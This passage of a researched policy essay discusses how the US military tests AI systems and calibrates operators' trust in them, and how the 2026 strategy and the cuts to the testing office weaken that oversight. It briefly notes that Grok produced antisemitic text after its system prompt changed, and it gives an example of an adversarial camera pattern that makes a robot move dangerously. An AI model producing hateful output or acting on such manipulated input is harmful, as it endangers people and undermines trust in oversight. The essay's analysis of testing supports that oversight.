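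Participants therefore responded to performance. Scielzo and Lin also conclude that early accuracy "anchored" participants' trust, and that a later change in accuracy did not significantly alter it. If so, a crew whose detector had worked all afternoon might keep trusting it after dark. But the experiment is only weak evidence of anchoring. The researchers compared average trust over whole missions, so early advice had longer to affect the average. Participants also had at most two recommendations in which to notice a change in accuracy. With a sample of 28, a real change in trust could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

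A long run of success may be more dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This suggests that good test results may not produce calibrated trust. The better a detector performs, the less practice its operators get at catching its mistakes. Simulated failures during training could give them some.

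Pilots in the simulator also found out after each decision whether they had been right, an advantage they might lack in combat. Without that feedback, a crew would have much less reason to adjust its trust.

### How researchers measure trust

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a system or watch how they use it. Surveys are cheap and can reach senior officers who have little time for simulators. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, varying the features of an imaginary system to find out which ones affected their answers. He found that technical, operational and oversight considerations all shaped the officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that service members can be skeptical of working alongside AI, contrary to a common assumption in the military.

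People's stated trust in AI may be a poor guide to how they act on its advice. On a survey scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average trust in AI was 0.61 and the public's was 0.59, but the public followed bad advice about twice as often. Individual attitudes to AI also did not predict who followed bad advice.

In the F-16 simulator, how often people followed the system's recommendations correlated with their answers to a questionnaire after each mission (0.48), but not significantly with the ratings they gave during missions. Scielzo and Lin also tried to measure trust by heart rate, but they lost much of the data, partly because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands. The pilots' heart rates changed slightly around when they learned whether a decision had been right, but that could reflect surprise or excitement as easily as trust.

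Testers need to know when a system's advice was right as well as how the operator behaved, because an operator who accepts 90 percent of the advice may be over-trusting a bad system or making sensible use of a good one. They can then calculate how often the operator follows right answers and how often the operator follows wrong ones. In the day-and-night example, an operator who always accepts the detector's answers follows 100 percent of both, and one who never uses it follows none of either. The operator who uses it only by day follows about 61 percent of its right answers and 11 percent of its wrong ones. Following right answers much more often than wrong ones suggests that the operator knows when to rely on the detector.

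Testers would have to measure these rates with the system's own crews, because a program cannot take them from a study of cadets identifying aircraft on a screen.

In 2023 the Pentagon was setting up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* describes its purpose as helping the armed forces evaluate the trustworthiness of AI systems, which is different from measuring how much people trust them. Kim Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, said the department was "taking some critical steps" on how humans and machines should share roles. The announcement gave no method for measuring calibrated trust and no results.

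## Other views on what should make military AI trusted

### Letting operators decide

Pinelis thinks evidence about a system should determine how much confidence its operators have in it. Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, wants operators' confidence to help determine whether the system goes ahead. Plummer (2025) observes in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* that nearly everyone wants the military to have "trustworthy" AI, but that engineers, policymakers and operators would each define the word differently.

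Engineers would ask for software that resists tampering and passes formal laboratory tests. Plummer expects this to produce systems that are secure but brittle, or that never reach the field. Lawyers and political appointees would ask for explanations and human control, which he suspects would mainly make it easier to blame someone after a failure. Operators want to know whether a system is easy to use and works in battle. Plummer thinks the Pentagon tends to favor whatever is easiest to measure and defend in a program review, and he recalls radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field.

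He wants Congress to require an "operator trust assessment" before an AI system enters production or deployment. The chief digital and AI officer would report directly to the secretary of defense as a "trust arbiter" and could hold a program back until operators showed confidence in it. In 2025 the department moved in the other direction by putting that officer's organization under its research and engineering branch, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Andrew Mapes, the organization's acting deputy chief, says the change has let it work faster.

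Pinelis could accept much of Plummer's program. Plummer would ask whether a system works when communications are poor, lightens the user's mental load, connects easily to other equipment and fails gracefully. Testers can answer all of these by watching representative users at work, and Pinelis's 2021 framework already covers workload and graceful failure. The overheating radios support the case for operational testing, which exists to catch such problems.

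But operators' confidence is weak evidence about dangers they have not encountered. If a system fails disastrously once in 1,000 uses, a crew that tries it 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no such failure. Crews may also trust a system because of what they hear about it, as the West Point cadets did when researchers told them an adviser was well tested. Plummer's assessment would be a good way to reject a system that nobody can use under pressure, but it would be weak grounds for approving one whose worst failures are rare.

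Testers often don't know what operators are currently using a system for. An article in War on the Rocks applies this point to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. It argues that no general evaluation can cover every changing tactical use of such a model, so operators need to build quality checks into their own procedures.

### Plans that nobody can mark right or wrong

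Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College thinks testers are wrong to measure reliability when AI writes plans and predicts what an enemy will do. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, accepts reliability as the standard for a model that identifies enemy vehicles. The operator may not know at the time whether a label is right, but someone can check it later and retrain the model. Battle plans can't be checked this way, because the best available plan can still fail and a plan based on a spurious correlation can succeed.

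He borrows a distinction from John Kay and Mervyn King's book *Radical Uncertainty* between "puzzles", which have right answers that more data and computing power help to find, and "mysteries", such as what an enemy intends, which have no objectively correct solution. He also cites the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who warn that highly reliable AI can dull its users' attention and erode their skills. A team could therefore perform worse even if its AI scored higher on reliability.

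Pfaff would judge the "fit" between the whole team of people and machines and the environment in which it operates. He divides fit into three parts:

- **Representational fit** is whether the system picks up the relevant information and presents it clearly, without costing its users too much effort.
- **Inferential fit** is whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations that suit the situation and can guide action.
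- **Adaptive fit** is whether timely decisions follow, and whether feedback leads the team to revise its picture of the situation.

Commanders would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for signs that the team's understanding was diverging from events. They would not expect to be right every time, just as predators, Pfaff writes, need to catch only enough prey to survive.

Pinelis could reply, in part, that her framework already tests people and machines together and separates decisions that have a right answer from those that do not. Testers can also evaluate plans without knowing whether any particular plan was correct. They could randomly assign staffs to plan with or without the AI and compare how often each group beats a live opponent in an exercise. For predictions, they could test calibration, as they would with a detector's probabilities.

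But such tests need a lot of data. Suppose staffs win half of their exercises without the AI and 60 percent with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, testers would need nearly 390 exercises with the AI and as many without it. No army will hold 780 large exercises to evaluate one planning tool. An army could simulate the exercises instead, but the result would depend on how accurately the programmers had modeled the enemy.

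Pfaff is therefore right that testers will have much less evidence about plans than about vehicle labels. But his own method provides even less, because it relies on a commander who watches one staff make a dozen decisions. That commander is also judging as a member of the team whose skills Pfaff fears AI will erode. Pfaff also doesn't say how good the fit must be for a mission.

### Fielding early to learn from use

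If exercises cannot supply enough evidence, the military could get more by putting systems into service sooner. The National Academies committee endorsed this idea in 2023 under the name "field to learn", provided that a certified team first tested the system rigorously, users then reported on it, and testers examined every update. The committee wanted the Air Force to lean toward caution until it had more experience with AI, but without becoming "lethargic". It also relayed a speaker's argument that an AI system may sometimes perform so well that leaders should field it even without full trust or a complete explanation of how it works.

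Delaying a system to test it can also lead to avoidable mistakes. The detector from the earlier example is right 95 percent of the time by day and 60 percent by night. Suppose a unit handles 1,000 cases a month, half of them at night, and testing would take six months. Without the detector, the unit makes 200 mistakes a month. If it gets the detector immediately and accepts every answer, it makes 225. Once it learns to ignore the detector at night, it makes 125. Counting all mistakes equally, early fielding leads to fewer mistakes over the six months if the crews discover the problem in less than four and a half months.

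Whether they would notice depends on feedback. A unit that inspects what it hit the next morning might notice within a week, while one that strikes from long range might never find out. A small test before fielding could also settle the matter. If the detector got 30 of 50 night cases right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy would be about 45 to 74 percent, below the 80 percent that operators achieve alone.

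Pinelis has also argued for this kind of early testing. At a panel reported by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, she said developers need early evaluations so they can fix mistakes before building on them. She wanted the tests to be frequent and repeatable, and wanted the government to enforce testing policies.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gave similar advice on weapons in general in December 2025. It recommended that the Pentagon's policies require early involvement of testers, repeated testing and continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. In an August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), lawmakers wrote that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the recommendations.

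### What the 2026 strategy does to testing

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went much further than the committee in the AI strategy he issued in January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well a model's behavior matches what people intend.

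The strategy mentions "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating "blockers", which could mean removing whatever slows testing down or treating testing as one of the obstacles. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favors the second reading. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth put testing in a similar list and said "we are blowing up these barriers".

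A new board may waive any requirement that is not in a statute, so the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapons remains mandatory. But the testing manual for AI that took effect in December 2024 is department policy, so the board could presumably waive any parts that go beyond the law.

Hegseth also wants users to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion". The Department of War strategy applies the same deadline to a chatbot service for three million military and civilian personnel and to AI agents for battle management, whose uses extend to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The National Academies committee wanted much more rigorous testing for systems critical to a mission or to safety than for other systems, a distinction the 30-day rule does not make.

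The strategy does call for evidence, most of it from use. Hegseth wants "continuous field experimentation", feedback within days, and measures of how much people use each system and how it helps the mission. Future funding will depend mainly on those measures. Usage is a dangerous measure because it rewards over-trust. The crew that accepts every answer uses the detector twice as much as the crew that switches it off at night, and makes more mistakes. Mission impact is a better measure if someone compares units that have the system with similar units that lack it.

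Hegseth's case depends on what rivals will do during a delay, and he doesn't estimate either risk. Pinelis could agree that delay leads to deaths and still ask for a short test of the most dangerous uses first. The test in the detector example used 50 cases.

### Whether the Pentagon has the evidence

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the Pentagon is doing even this much. In 2025 its AI office awarded four contracts for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models on the market. Khlaaf told the news site DefenseScoop that proper testing and risk assessment take far longer than the office had spent. She judged from published evaluations that the models would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military uses. She also considers commercial models a greater safety and security threat than models built for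 the military.

She accepts that experimental projects may not need such checks. But the office had announced that these models would address "critical national security challenges", and for that purpose she wants an independent assessor to verify the companies' claims. Her verdict on the four models applies only to the versions available in 2025, though her demand for independent verification applies to any version.

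Khlaaf said that the recent halving of the Pentagon's operational test office "speaks for itself". Hegseth had ordered the cut on May 27 in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He limited the office to 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel, ended its contractor support and promised to save more than $300 million a year. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that no law required and that made it harder to field the best systems quickly.

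The size of the cut depends on what one counts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes an official's figure of 94 staff before the order, so Khlaaf's "half" is about right. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the GAO found a steeper fall in civilian posts, from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. The rows of a unit-by-unit table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to only 89 posts before the order, then 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, which suggests that the office has regained some of the posts it lost.

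The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some programs had ended or merged. The remaining staff told auditors that they had more programs to cover, or programs in unfamiliar fields. They thought weapons had become more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access for about two months to test data held by the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Pinelis once worked. The GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

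Congress responded with a law requiring the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. It also told the office to report on the effects of the reorganization, but the office missed the deadline and still had not reported by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That summer the office removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026), so allies, whom Pinelis counts among the people who need evidence, can no longer look up its findings there.

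These figures show that the Pentagon has fewer independent testers at a time when it wants to field AI faster. But they cover weapons of every kind, and do not show how many AI systems lost oversight or whether the office would otherwise have tested the four commercial models. AFCEA reported that Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot who sat on the panel with Pinelis, warned that without more capability inside the department "warfighters are going to die". She opposes putting generative AI in any safety-critical system, especially while no part of the government can evaluate it.

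Khlaaf's objection is compatible with Pinelis's standard, since a model without good evidence deserves little confidence. The objection is harder to reconcile with Pinelis's 2022 remark that the department will not use untested systems, which now looks optimistic for models that must reach users within 30 days.

### Confidence that lapses

Khlaaf's best example of the risk is Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and produced other antisemitic text after xAI changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question. If a tester had approved Grok the day before the change, the test would no longer have reflected how it behaved, even though nobody had retrained it.

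The most developed answer to this problem comes from Pinelis's former office, her present laboratory and MITRE. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". Pinelis did not co-write the paper, but Elliott did, the test chief who used the "justified confidence" formula in 2022.

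The process has three phases. Developers first write down what the system is for, what misuse is foreseeable, what claims need support and who will accept the evidence. They then test, fix and retest until the reviewers accept the case. After fielding, they monitor the system for changes in its data or performance and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears. They must manage retraining as a modification. The assurance no longer holds if the system operates outside its scope.

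Putting all the evidence into one argument can also expose risks that specialists miss when they work separately. Kapusta and colleagues imagine a robot that passes a cybersecurity test for ordinary software flaws and a separate safety review of its mechanical parts. Neither team notices that an attacker could make the robot move dangerously by placing a specially designed pattern in front of its camera.

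This answers much of the worry about whether test results carry over to war, at least for a system with one job. A vehicle detector can have a scope such as "desert, daylight, this camera", but a chatbot for three million people has no obvious scope. A good score for summarizing supply reports tells testers little about how well it drafts orders. Lawfare also notes that generative AI needs different test methods from models that classify or predict. The department could write a separate claim for each important use, but it would then have to keep people from relying on the model for other uses.

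Frequent model updates multiply the work of testing. Suppose the department receives a new model every month and runs 300 trials for each of ten uses, to show that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. That makes 36,000 trials a year. If an expert needs ten minutes to grade each answer, the grading takes 6,000 hours, or about three people working full time. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent would take ten times as many trials and about 30 people. The Pentagon can afford that much testing of models. But it cannot easily repeat experiments with crews and realistic missions every month, so evidence about how people use the model will usually come from an earlier version.

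The department also has to know when a model changes. The framework requires developers to control which version is running, which they can do only if the vendor tells them about any change to the model or its system prompt. A contract could require the vendor to do so.

### Who accepts the evidence

Under the framework, a system is "assured" when the "relevant stakeholders" have sufficient confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. Tate had given this role to the authorities who permit a system's use. The newer wording can include operators, which brings it closer to Pinelis's view. It also gives Plummer some of what he wants, since operators would have to see an argument and its evidence before accepting it.

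Kapusta and colleagues deliberately set no acceptable level of performance or risk and assign no roles. Developers, with guidance from their organizations, establish the criteria and procedures by which stakeholders express their confidence. A developer under pressure to deliver within 30 days could choose reviewers who are easy to satisfy. Khlaaf's independent assessor would guard against this, as would a firm rule about which uses need approval from someone outside the program.

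The framework is a proposal, and the 2026 strategy may limit how far the department follows it. Hegseth directed the AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the strategy, including its emphasis on speed. Reviewers are also scarce. The Pentagon office chosen in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).
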